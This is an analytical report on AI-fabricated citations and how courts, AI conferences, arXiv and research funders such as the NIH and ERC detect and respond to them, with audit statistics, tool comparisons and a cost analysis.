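A citation that software cannot find may still be real. Of the 27,949 distinct citations in the original briefs behind LePhantomCite, a CourtListener lookup failed to find 2,854, or about 10%. Most of these used the numbering systems of the commercial databases Westlaw and Lexis. At that rate, a simple lookup would flag about four real citations in a typical 40-citation brief. If 1% of all citations were invented, only about one in eleven flagged citations would be an invented one, much the same as for Claude Code.

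A better agent checks other sources before it flags a citation as false. In one test, GPT-5 could not find *Walters v. Benedict College* on CourtListener, but it searched the web, found another federal court document that cited the decision under the same Westlaw number, and correctly concluded that the case was real. The test excerpts contained 132 sound citations that a CourtListener search did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87 of them as false, GPT-5 flagged 33 and Claude Code flagged 14.

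Naboulsi had the same problem on a larger scale. To find out which of 40,840 AI-written citations in law, science and medicine were real, Naboulsi first looked them up in five databases, including CourtListener for case law. This lookup matched the human labels for only 46% of a sample of 50 citations checked by hand. It could not distinguish nonexistent sources from those the databases did not cover. Since 88% of the sample was real, at least 21 of the 27 mistakes involved real citations that the lookup failed to confirm.

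Naboulsi then added a second stage, a language model that searched the web for the citations the first stage had not confirmed. Agreement on the same sample rose to 96%, but calling every citation real would have scored 88%. On a harder sample of 150, with more fabrications, the two stages together were right 71.9% of the time and caught 78% of the fabrications. Naboulsi labeled both samples alone, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed.

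The second stage also went from labeling 37% of the citations it examined as fabricated to labeling about 50% partway through the work, although the mix of material had hardly changed. Naboulsi could not establish why. A court that tests a tool before buying it would therefore need to keep testing it afterwards.

Court opinions are hard to access partly because of policy. US judicial opinions are in the public domain, but no single free service has all of them. PACER, the federal courts' records system, charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 per search. Page numbers are another obstacle because many come from commercial publishers' editions. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, 19.9% of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

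CourtListener also does not show whether a case is still good law, so software that relies on it could approve a real, accurately described decision that a higher court has since overruled. Statutes pose a similar problem because a checker that holds only the current text may compare a citation with the wrong version. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that half of 156,650 Thai court decisions cite law that has since changed.

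Canada has gone further than the United States in making its case law free. Its law societies fund CanLII, a nonprofit database with judgments from all Canadian courts and generally complete coverage since 2001. An Ontario tribunal could therefore tell a person without a lawyer that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII", which a US judge could not fairly say about CourtListener.

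CanLII does not allow automated agents to use it, according to Liu and colleagues, so although a Canadian can easily check ten citations by hand, an outside developer cannot build a free tool to check ten thousand. In the United States, developers can connect software to CourtListener, but its coverage has gaps. A court-run checker would work best with a database that has CanLII's coverage and is open to software like CourtListener. Governments could provide both without waiting for better AI.

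### Screening a brief as it is filed

Liu and colleagues suggest that courts screen citations at or before filing. They point to Los Angeles County, where Stanford researchers have helped introduce AI tools that look for defects in requests for default judgments. Courts can already buy citation screening. eCourtDate's *AI Detection* describes a product that checks cited cases against real sources and has a person confirm or dismiss each flag.

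Other proposals would have filers supply something for the software to check. National Law Review's *Why AI disclosure rules do not stop hallucinated citations and what could* suggests that filers attach every case they cite. The federal e-filing system, CM/ECF, could then compare the attachments with the brief's table of authorities. This would catch a filer who had never looked for the cases. The lawyers in *Mata* gave the court copies of decisions that ChatGPT had written, so the system would have stopped them only if it also compared the attachments with a trusted database.

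Another National Law Review article proposes that every citation include a link to an authoritative source. Links would save the brief's readers time, and a writer who cannot find a page to link to would be alerted that the source may not exist. But a link to a real case does not show that the case contains the quotation. People without a Westlaw subscription would also have trouble linking to an opinion that is not in any free database.

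A court could get more from screening by showing the flags to the filer first. If one citation in 100 is bad, Claude Code's 70 flags would be spread over 25 briefs of 40 citations each. Each filer would spend around 15 minutes checking about three flags, while a single clerk would need almost six hours to check all 70. A correction before filing also requires nothing of the opponent. If the filer keeps a flagged citation, the system could request a copy of the case or a note saying where to find it. Clerks would then have a much shorter list to check.

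This would especially help people without lawyers, since many do not know that a chatbot can invent a case and would find out before they faced a fine. But a court should not reject a document just because software flagged it. A false alarm on the last day of an appeal period could make someone miss the chance to appeal.

Courts could also use screening to test compliance with certification rules. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports one such rule, which requires human review of AI-assisted filings.

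Courts would be safest starting with software that checks whether each case exists and whether its name matches the citation, because software already does this well and a person can quickly settle a doubtful flag. Software could then search for quotations wherever the court has the full text. It is less reliable at judging whether a case supports an argument, and such a flag can take 30 minutes to resolve.

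Filers may take a clean result as approval of the whole brief, whatever the software checked. The State Farm lawyer wrongly assumed that a legal AI platform had checked the citations. Filers would trust a court's own system even more, so its report would need to list what the system had checked and state that nobody had yet read the cases.

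## Invented references that peer reviewers missed

Unlike a court filing, a scientific paper has no opponent who gains by exposing a false citation. It has only a few peer reviewers, usually unpaid volunteers from the same field, who judge whether the work is new, whether the evidence supports the conclusions and whether the result is important enough to publish. They use the reference list mainly to see whether the authors know the earlier research, which they can judge by skimming it for familiar names and noticing what is missing.

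Checking that every reference exists would add hours to a reviewer's work. The chairs of ICLR, a large annual AI conference, collected 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers for the 2026 meeting, or about 4.2 each. If each paper had 40 references and opening each one took five minutes, a reviewer would spend 14 hours just confirming that the cited works exist. Searching for a title might take only a minute, but the searches would still take almost three hours in total.

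Reviewers are also short of time. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes how conferences have lowered their standards for reviewers as submissions grow and assign people papers on unfamiliar topics. Some conferences can reject a late reviewer's own paper, which encourages reviewers to finish on time. A reviewer working outside their specialty is unlikely to notice that a paper with a plausible title does not exist.

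### What the conference audits counted

GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, another large AI conference. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 fabricated references that the company's staff confirmed by hand. It gives the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another, about 1% either way. The software flags a reference if it cannot find the work or if only part of the entry matches a real one, so the list includes real papers with invented authors.

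At least three reviewers had read each paper, and NeurIPS had told them to flag hallucinations. They missed even references to papers by "John Smith and Jane Doe" and "Firstname Lastname". Most of the other false references were harder to spot. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted the 100 references by their most obvious fault and found that 66 were completely invented and 27 mixed real and false details. Another four had a working identifier that led to a different paper, so a reviewer who clicked on it might have seen a real paper and stopped checking. More than 90% of the affected papers had only one or two false references.

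GPTZero has a commercial interest in these results. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* points out that the company used the audit to promote its new citation checker. Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that ICLR had also hired GPTZero to check submissions.

An independent check mostly supports GPTZero's list, though. In *Is This the Real Life?*, Stringhini and Blackburn ran their free checker, Hallucinator, on 50 of the affected papers. It flagged 71 of GPTZero's 100 references, misread three, and passed the other 26 because they had been corrected in the published papers. It also found 36 false references that GPTZero had not listed, so the original count was probably too low.

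Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) report in *Phantom References* that about one in twenty 2025 papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, had at least two likely fabricated references. They counted only works that do not exist and references with badly wrong author lists, and ignored errors such as a wrong year. For NeurIPS that would be around 265 papers, five times GPTZero's count, even though GPTZero included papers with only one false reference.

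Part of the gap comes from what each team reported. Shmatko and colleagues wrote that they had found hundreds of false references but published only 100, while Russinovich and colleagues estimated how common likely fabrications were across whole conferences. False alarms affect that estimate more, because even a small error rate adds up over a long reference list. If software wrongly flagged 0.7% of sound references at random, about one in twenty papers with 50 references would get two or more false flags. But false alarms should also affect papers from before ChatGPT, and the team found increases after its release at several conferences, so at least some of the rise is probably real.

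Sakai and colleagues studied ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on language processing. They extracted 741,656 references from 17,842 papers published in 2024 and 2025. To keep the work manageable, they focused on references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv, the main site where computer scientists post papers before peer review. Software then compared each title with those in several databases, using the formula

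similarity = 1 − *d* ÷ *L*,

where *d* is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other, and *L* is the length of the longer title. If no title scored at least 0.9, the software flagged the reference. A 60-character title could differ from a real one by six characters and still pass. This allows for typing errors but also lets through close imitations.

The software flagged references in 2,950 papers, and the researchers checked those references by hand. They counted a reference as false if they could not find the work, or if they found a similar one but at least two key details, such as title and authors, were wrong. Only 295 papers contained a confirmed false reference; the other 90% were false alarms. The number of confirmed papers rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025, and they made up 3.7% of papers at the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. The researchers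 call these figures a lower bound.

An audit that skips the manual check can greatly overstate the number of fabricated references. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an audit of survey papers about language models, put the share of fabricated references at 17%. The revised version puts it at about 0.14% and attributes the earlier figure to the way the software had extracted and classified citations. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, a manual check of 464 suspicious references confirmed 30 fabrications in 14 papers.

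### Journal articles

Journals have the same problem, though probably in a smaller share of papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares two audits that each covered about 2.5 million papers. In one, published in the medical journal *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues checked biomedical articles from PubMed Central, a free archive, and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026.

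The other audit, by Zhao and colleagues, covered PubMed Central and three sites for papers that have not been peer reviewed. They measured the share of cited titles they could not find in scholarly databases, then subtracted the share that had been untraceable before language models. They estimated that 146,932 references in 2025 were hallucinated, including 0.27% of all references in PubMed Central.

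These results differ more than they appear to. At about 50 references per paper, a rate of 0.27% would mean roughly 1,350 false references per 10,000 papers. That is about 26 times the rate in the *Lancet* audit, which the librarian Aaron Tay reports found 51.3 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025.

The difference in method probably explains much of this gap. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number, which are permanent identifiers for published works, so they missed invented references with no identifier. They counted a reference as invented only if its identifier did not match the cited work and its title could not be found. Zhao and colleagues could include references without identifiers, but their estimate would also rise if authors had begun citing more real material that the databases do not cover. The true figure for PubMed Central is probably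 somewhere in between. Neither audit proves that AI wrote a particular false reference, since firms that sell fake papers also invent references.

| Audit | Material | What counted as false | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | 4,841 NeurIPS papers, 2025 | Missing or badly altered work, confirmed by hand | About 1% of papers |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers, 2025 | Missing work or badly wrong authors, judged likely | About 5% of papers had two or more |
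| Sakai and colleagues | Language-processing papers, 2025 | Missing work or two wrong details, confirmed by hand | 2.6% of papers |
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical articles, 2025 | Mismatched identifier and untraceable title | 0.2% of papers |
| Zhao and colleagues | PubMed Central, 2025 | Rise in untraceable titles since language models | 0.27% of references |

Another audit, *GhostCite* (2026), covered 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025. According to Tay, it found invalid or fabricated citations in 1.07% of them. That average doesn't show the recent growth, because most of the period was before ChatGPT or soon after its release. The researchers also surveyed 97 colleagues, and 41.5% said they copied reference entries into their papers without checking them.

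### How RefChecker resolves a reference

Russinovich and colleagues ran their audit with RefChecker, a free program. Russinovich, who developed it, explains in *RefChecker* that the program extracts the title, authors, year and identifiers from each entry in a paper's reference list. It then looks for a match in five databases, including Semantic Scholar and CrossRef, and compares the details.

RefChecker gives only a warning for small differences, such as a year that is off by one. It sends the reference to a language model if it cannot find the work, if a link or identifier leads to a different paper, or if fewer than 60% of the cited authors match (for references with three or more authors). The model must then search the web for a page devoted to the cited work. A mention in another paper's reference list is not enough, which is sensible because authors may copy citations of invented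 papers from one another.

If the model finds a page, RefChecker compares the reference with the details on that page, in case the databases supplied the wrong edition or a similarly titled work. Finally, it rates fabrication as likely, uncertain or unlikely.

In one large scan, this cost about $0.04 a paper. At that price, checking all 5,290 accepted NeurIPS papers would cost

5,290 × $0.04 = about $212.

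That pays for the software but not for people to confirm what it flags. Sakai and colleagues' simpler method flagged 16.5% of papers, with an average of 1.4 suspicious references per flagged paper. At the same rate, NeurIPS would have about 1,200 flagged references, which would take 100 hours to check at five minutes each. RefChecker's web search should clear some of these automatically.

Badalova and Mayr tested RefChecker and four other programs on 104 references from three documents, including 33 with problems. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33, more than any other program, but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker, another free program, wrongly flagged only 20 but missed 15 of the problems. The test was small and counted wrong venues and broken identifiers as problems, along with invented works, so it does not show how often RefChecker calls a real paper a likely fabrication.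 Still, the programs' errors show why a conference, like a court, should not act on their results alone.

Some flags come from ordinary inconsistencies in the records. In a sample report, RefChecker marks an author error because a paper cites "Minh-Thang Luong" and the database lists "Thang Luong". Stringhini and Blackburn found that Hallucinator also had trouble with words hyphenated across lines and company reports with no named authors.

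Conversely, a database can contain an invented work. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent ACL paper that other papers had cited. An author who copied that entry would have a false reference without using AI. Ansari traced one of the NeurIPS fabrications to an earlier version of another paper and suggests that a language model may have learned it there.

RefChecker also cannot determine whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it. Tay tested Consensus and Undermind, two AI search tools that retrieve papers before citing them, and found no invented works among 100 references. Researchers who switch to such tools should produce far fewer invented references, but they can still cite a real study for a claim it does not support.

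### ICLR 2026: screening 19,525 submissions

ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. Its rules allowed authors and reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the results. In a statement during the review period, ICLR said it would desk-reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use, meaning the chairs would refuse them without judging their scientific merit. Hallucinated references were also grounds for desk rejection.

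The chairs screened the submissions with software that extracted the references and searched for them in databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign paper's title into English. Area chairs, who each oversee a group of papers, checked the flagged references first. The program chairs, who run the whole selection, then rechecked them all. At least three people looked at each flagged paper, and authors could appeal a rejection.

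ICLR desk-rejected 779 papers, about 4% of submissions, for procedural and content violations of all kinds. The chairs said the reference checks partly explain why the total was high, but they did not say how many papers were rejected for false references, how many the software had flagged, or how long the checking took.

As a rough estimate, if the software flagged references at the rate in Sakai and colleagues' study, ICLR would have had about 4,500 to check. If three people each spent five minutes on every flagged reference, the work would take around 1,100 hours. If every reviewer had instead checked all 40 references in each assigned paper, at the same five minutes each, the 76,139 reviews would have taken an extra 254,000 hours. Central screening takes much less time because software clears most references, and people do not have to check the same sound references several times.

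Even so, most of the extra work fell on the area chairs and program chairs. They were already busy because someone had leaked the identities of many reviewers and authors, and ICLR had responded by assigning new area chairs to every paper.

Some reviewers were having AI write their reviews. According to Stringhini and Blackburn, the company behind the Pangram detector estimated in November 2025 that AI had written 21% of ICLR reviews. That would be about 16,000 of the 76,139. The estimate depends on a detector, and ICLR considers such tools far from perfect. The chairs ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs only about those that both had flagged as entirely AI-written.

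The area chairs then judged the quality of these reviews. ICLR did not want to punish someone who had used AI to tidy up a sound review, but said it would drop reviewers who repeatedly wrote poor ones. It also warned that it could reject a reviewer's own papers if their review contained false claims or invented references.

A careless AI review can also waste the authors' time. The Decoder describes a team that withdrew its ICLR paper in protest, saying that reviewers had used AI and criticized the paper for lacking experiments that were in it.

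AISTATS, a smaller conference on AI and statistics, banned AI-written reviews. According to an email quoted by a commenter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, the conference lowered the decision on an offending reviewer's own paper by one level, and 15 papers lost their place as a result. A paper chosen for special attention would have lost only that distinction. The rule gives reviewers a personal reason to write their own reviews, but the penalty depends more on the quality of their paper than on what they did.

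### ACL 2026: rejection after acceptance

ACL found many false references only after it had accepted the papers. Reviewers had already found some, and the conference rejected those papers during review. But when organizers checked the final versions of accepted papers, they found more than 100 that cited nonexistent work. ACL says software flagged possible problems and senior organizers confirmed them by hand. The chairs rejected these papers too, although they knew some authors might have made travel plans. The association's executive later decided that the papers had to go through the normal resubmission process.

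By that stage, reviewers had already spent time on the papers, and others may have to review them again after resubmission. An earlier scan would have avoided much of this work. The ACL chairs note that an automated system was easier to use on accepted papers because they no longer had to stay anonymous.

At RefChecker's price, scanning all 19,525 ICLR submissions would cost $781, compared with $214 for the 5,355 that were accepted, so cost is not a good reason to wait until acceptance. The bigger difference is in human work, since scanning every submission produces almost four times as many flags to check. A final scan is still useful because authors add references while revising, and Sakai and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whether authors have made the corrections reviewers asked for. The software for both scans at ICLR would cost about $1,000.

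Smaller conferences have found similar shares of papers with false references. Stringhini and Blackburn, who helped run two of them, confirmed false references in 8 of 408 submissions to one and 11 of about 300 to the other. One invented paper was credited to a fellow chair, who had to check their own publications to be sure they had not written it. USENIX Security rejected 21 of 1,181 papers for false references in its first 2026 submission round.

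Authors could run the same check before submitting. It costs four cents, reviewing the flagged references takes a few minutes, and it could save them from losing an accepted paper. Sakai and colleagues recommend giving authors such a tool and oppose immediate penalties, because people can copy false entries from databases in good faith. Their paper appeared in the ACL 2026 proceedings, from which the organizers had just removed more than 100 others.

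### arXiv's tighter rules

Many computer scientists read new work on arXiv months before a journal or conference has reviewed it. Volunteer moderators check that submissions are suitable but do not review the science. In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles (summaries of earlier research) and position papers (arguments for a view) unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed and accepted them (*Attention Authors* (2025)). According to 404 Media, arXiv complained that many of the review articles it received were "little more than annotated bibliographies".

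Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested whether review papers were the main problem. Two detection methods found that AI-written text was more common in review papers than in other papers. But there are many more non-review papers, so the estimated number of AI-written papers was almost six times higher outside the restricted category. The rule restricting review papers could also halve the number of papers in the field of computers and society. It may save moderators some work, but it misses most AI-written papers and keeps out many that people wrote themselves.

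The rule also sends review articles to peer reviewers, who have no better record than moderators of checking references. Peer reviewers can judge whether a review article is useful, which moderators cannot, but a journal that wants to catch invented sources will need its own screening.

In 2026 arXiv introduced a rule that lets it suspend authors for a year if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", in the words of its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, quoted by CERN Courier (2026). This includes hallucinated references and leftover chatbot comments. Tay adds that after the suspension, arXiv will accept an author's work only if a peer-reviewed journal or conference has already accepted it. The penalty gives authors a much stronger reason to check their work than the risk of losing a single paper. But someone still has to find the evidence, and Times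 Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* reports doubts about whether arXiv can enforce the rule.

Submissions nearly doubled from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Those 40,363 papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced a limit from 1 October on how often each person can submit. Moderators used to restrict only the few people who submitted far more than one person could plausibly write, but AI has made that amount hard to judge.

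Submissions reached 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), but October has an extra day, and the daily average was about 1,350 in both months. The limit may have slowed the growth, but one month is too little to tell. A limit on each author also cannot do much if the growth comes from many people who each submit a little more.

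### Does a false reference invalidate a paper?

After GPTZero published its list, the NeurIPS board said that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of AI, "the content of the papers themselves are not necessarily invalidated". It gave the example of an author who gives a language model a partial description of a real source and asks it to format the reference. The model might get the details wrong, but this would not affect the experiments.

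*Machine learning research is not serious research and therefore hallucinated references*, a post on Gelman's blog signed by Jessica, argues that conferences should treat an invented reference like an invented experimental result. Authors cite earlier work to support their claims, so an invented reference is false evidence. She counts a reference as invented only if it is so wrong that an average reader cannot work out, in a reasonable time, which paper the author meant.

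Jessica accepts that such errors can be accidental. Just before a deadline, a friend gave a language model a correct reference list and asked it to fix the formatting. The model added a nonexistent paper and listed the friend as a co-author. Jessica still doesn't think this is an excuse, because she says machine learning researchers know what these models do and should leave time to check. She cares less about whether NeurIPS corrects or retracts the 2025 papers than about whether it tolerates more like them.

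The board and Jessica are partly answering different questions. A proof can be correct even if the introduction cites a nonexistent paper, as the board says, but Jessica is also right that a conference can demand care without first showing that the result is wrong. The board's formatting example could easily explain the 27 references in Ansari's study that mixed real and false details, but it is less convincing for the 66 with no recognizable source.

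Others go further and treat a false reference as a sign that the rest of the paper is unreliable. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, said that if authors did not check a model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". Stringhini and Blackburn add that correcting the reference is not enough, because the claim that AI attached to it stays in the paper. This objection seems strong when the model wrote both the claim and its source, but weak when it only garbled the entry for a paper the author had read.

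Researchers could test whether false references predict other errors by trying to reproduce the results of papers with invented references and of similar papers without them. No one seems to have done so. GPTZero's chief executive told Goldman that about half of the affected NeurIPS papers were probably AI-generated or had used AI heavily, but that is not direct evidence of whether their results were right. The case for rejecting every such paper therefore rests more on the need to deter carelessness than on evidence that the science is bad.

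Rejecting papers for false references may also make those references a less useful sign of careless work. Once authors know that conferences scan for them, a careless author can run RefChecker, replace whatever it flags and leave the argument unchecked. Stringhini and Blackburn considered this risk before releasing their own tool. They concluded that replacing invented references with real ones was still an improvement, because readers can then check the claim against the paper cited.

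Spinellis (2026), in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, suggests that authors include in each paper machine-readable details from the official registry for every cited work with a DOI. A conference could compare these details with the registry automatically, and people would need to look up only the works without a DOI. This should avoid many false alarms, since software would no longer have to extract titles and authors from a formatted page.

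But Spinellis doubts that better checks would solve what he sees as the main problem, which is that long reference lists no longer show that authors have studied their field. He suggests that conferences ask for fewer references, each tied to a particular claim, and replace the usual survey of related work with a saved record of an AI-assisted literature search. He points out that Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity had no references.

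Cutting a reference list from 40 to 10 would reduce the time needed to check that every reference exists from 200 minutes to 50, and might leave a reviewer time to read the sources that matter most. The Einstein example is less persuasive, because in 1905 there was far less physics to cite and far fewer people were competing to publish it. Modern reviewers rely on the survey of related work to judge whether a result is new. A saved search would show them what the author looked for, but they would still need to know the field to notice what the search had missed.

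## Grant applications at the NIH and other research funders

Grant reviewers judge a plan, unlike conference reviewers, who judge finished work. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, three scientists each write a critique of an application. The larger panel they belong to votes on which applications to discuss and gives each of those an overall score. NIH staff and advisory councils then use the critiques and scores to decide what to fund.

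Reed (2025) reports in *Emergency Modifications to NIH Peer Review* that NIH cancelled over 370 panel meetings during a government shutdown in the fall of 2025. NIH had enlisted more than 11,000 reviewers for these meetings to assess more than 24,000 applications. At three critiques per application, they would write 72,000 critiques, or six or seven each. If each critique takes four hours, which is only an assumption, the work would take 288,000 hours.

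Software that looks up references would save very little of that time, because reviewers mostly have to judge whether an experiment would answer the question, whether the team could carry it out and whether the answer would matter. Reviewers can't look these things up in a database, because nobody has done the work yet.

Polished writing no longer helps reviewers tell strong proposals from weak ones, and according to *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), a coherent work plan doesn't either, because a language model can supply both. A weak proposal can therefore take as long to read as a strong one.

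### The NIH policy of July 2025

NIH first reacted to a small number of very prolific applicants. In a July 30, 2025 notice, it reported evidence that AI tools had enabled some principal investigators, the scientists who lead projects, to submit more than 40 applications in a single round (NIH, 2025). Forty applications need 120 critiques, the full load of about 18 reviewers.

Since September 25, 2025, NIH has accepted no more than six applications a year from each principal investigator. Resubmissions count towards the six, but training and conference grants do not. NIH also refuses to consider applications if they, or any of their sections, are "substantially developed by AI". If it detects the AI use only after awarding a grant, it can refer the matter to the Office of Research Integrity, which deals with research misconduct. Meanwhile, it can disallow costs, withhold future awards, or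 suspend or terminate the grant.

NIH's *Apply Responsibly* still lets applicants use AI "in limited aspects" to reduce paperwork, but does not say how much use is substantial. Reviewers may not use generative AI for their critiques. This ban keeps unpublished ideas out of chatbots, and NIH has reason to worry about AI-written reviews after what happened at ICLR. But it also leaves reviewers reading at the same speed while AI lets applicants write faster.

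The ban on AI-developed applications is hard to enforce. NIH says it uses the latest detection technology, but detectors make too many mistakes for a flag to prove much. Some universities have taken on part of the enforcement. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* says investigators at the University of California, San Francisco, must certify that AI did not substantially develop their application. Because the certification covers who wrote the text, an investigator could honestly sign it for a proposal written without AI and full of mistakes, but not for one written with heavy use of AI and checked line by line.

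### What happened after the cap

The cap of six applications was unlikely to reduce the total much, because only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024. Even if each of them had sent ten and everyone else had sent one, the cap would have removed less than 5% of the total.

NIH later reviewed a record 33,640 applications for its May 2026 council round, according to its *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). By September it had more than 35,000 for the January 2027 round, before the small-business applications had come in. The total might have been higher without the cap, particularly if more people had submitted 40 at a time, but NIH does not seem to have published how many applications it turned away.

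NIH panels now discuss 30% to 35% of applications instead of about half. For the May round, that would be around 11,000 discussions instead of nearly 17,000. NIH introduced the change to clear the backlog from the shutdown and has kept it because of the number of applications. The change shortens meetings, but three reviewers still have to read and critique every application. NIH can also fund an application from the middle third without panel discussion, so other panel members have less chance to correct a reviewer who has misjudged it.

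The record could also have causes other than AI. NIH made fewer awards in fiscal 2025 than its average for the previous three years, although it spent more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration*. A policy of paying for several years of a grant at once probably contributed to the drop. Scientists who would have won a grant under the old policy have to apply again.

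All of this evidence concerns volume, and no funder seems to have published a case in which a panel found an invented reference or another factual error introduced by AI. The 2025 notice mentions fabricated citations only as a risk. In its May 2026 guidance, NIH (2026) says it has "occasionally observed challenges" with AI tools and warns that presenting nonexistent references as real could count as fabricating data, but it gives no cases or numbers.

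Grant applications must contain some AI-generated errors, since the same scientists write the papers in which auditors have found invented references. But applications and critiques are confidential, so when a reviewer mentions a false reference in a critique, nobody outside NIH and the applicant's team may ever hear about it. Outsiders cannot scan rejected applications the way they could scan published NeurIPS papers.

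### Rising numbers at other funders

The broadest figures come from a 2026 *Nature* commentary by Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon, director of the Research on Research Institute (RoRI). They collected application counts from 12 funders in six countries and the European Union. Compared with 2022, applications were up 17% in 2024 and 57% in 2025, according to RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* The increase ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

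These figures imply that applications grew by about 34% in 2025 alone, twice as much as in the previous two years together. ChatGPT was available throughout, so its release cannot explain the timing by itself. Better models may have caused the jump, but funding also became tighter. Salmon notes in *the challenges of grant assessment reform* (2026) that British researchers have fewer opportunities in some areas and are under more pressure to win particular grants. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that Rees and Wilsdon think AI played a significant part but write that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint" its effect.

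The same article reports that only 5% of applications fell below the quality threshold in 2025, compared with 20% in 2018. Some of that improvement may predate ChatGPT, but it makes reviewing harder whatever the cause. Rees calls the problem "quality compression" in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026). Good writing improves the weakest proposals but not the best, so reviewers have more trouble telling excellent ideas from adequate ones.

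The European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual scientists and small teams, has had some of the sharpest growth in applications. According to Leptin (2026), in *ERC President explains stricter application measures amid rising demand for funding*, its 91 panels used to handle 50 to 150 proposals each, and some now have more than 250. If a panel spent 40 hours of its one-week session on discussion, it would have 16 minutes per proposal for 150 proposals and less than ten for 250.

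ERC panels score proposals at a first step, and applicants with the lower scores are temporarily excluded: a B rules them out of the next yearly competition and a C out of the next two. On April 16, 2026, Leptin announced that each exclusion would last a year longer. Researchers objected that this punished people for applications they had made in 2024 and 2025 under more lenient rules. More than 1,000 signed a letter of protest, according to Science|Business' *European Research Council reversal follows a backlash against new measures*. Thirteen days after the announcement, ERC (2026) dropped the extra year for its main individual grants. It kept wider restrictions for Synergy Grants, which fund teams, and left the 2028 rules undecided.

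The next Starting Grant competition, for early-career scientists, drew 7,710 applications, up 60% from 4,807. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) puts the projected success rate at 4.8%, down from 8.8%. The ERC had also widened eligibility, so AI and the reversal don't explain the whole increase. Scientists can now apply at any time in the first ten years after their PhD, rather than only between two and seven years after it. Applications from the United States had already risen by 120% in an earlier round, compared with 17% overall, according to Briefly's *US grant applicants surge at prestigious European research agency*.

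Falling success rates can also add to the growth in applications. An applicant with average chances needs about 11 attempts per grant at a success rate of 8.8% and about 21 at 4.8%, and AI makes the extra ten much less work to write.

### AI use, funding success and sameness

The best evidence on how AI affects proposals comes from Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*. Two large US universities gave them about 4,100 confidential proposals to NIH and 1,600 to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields of science. These included rejected proposals, which researchers rarely get to study. The team also analyzed the public abstracts of 74,000 NIH and 57,000 NSF awards.

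To estimate AI use, they compared the words in abstracts from 2021 with those in versions that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. They then treated each newer abstract as a mixture,

(1 − *α*) × human text + *α* × AI text,

and looked for the value of *α* that best fitted its words. For grants starting in 2023 to 2025, many abstracts had an *α* near zero, while a second group clustered around 10% to 15%.

To measure distinctiveness, the researchers converted each abstract into a set of numbers representing its content and calculated its average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before. They then ranked the abstracts from 0 to 100. They also compared each investigator's proposals only with others by the same investigator, so differences in ability between scientists who use AI and those who don't cannot alone explain the results.

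High AI use (the 75th percentile) was associated with lower distinctiveness than low use (the 25th percentile), by about four points for NIH awards and five for NSF awards. For NIH proposals, it was also associated with a funding chance about four percentage points higher, for example 24% instead of 20%. The researchers found no significant difference in success at NSF.

Wording alone probably doesn't explain the lower distinctiveness, because when Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite the 2021 abstracts, their average distinctiveness hardly changed. But investigators may use AI more for their safer projects, which could be closer to past awards and easier to fund anyway, so the team describes the results as correlations. The data come from abstracts and provide little evidence of how people used AI in the rest of the proposal.

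The results also don't show that NIH reviewers fund bad science because it is well written. NIH awards with more AI use led to about 5% more papers in their first year or two, though not to significantly more highly cited ones. The worry is more about which ideas get funded than about the accuracy of proposals, which the study did not measure. If AI steers applicants towards what an agency funded last year, public money may support fewer unusual ideas even if every proposal is sound.

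### Who would bear the cost of each remedy

Funders can reduce the reviewers' work in several ways, but most of them move the cost to someone else.

| Remedy | Who saves work | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on applications | Reviewers, if many people exceed it | Prolific applicants |
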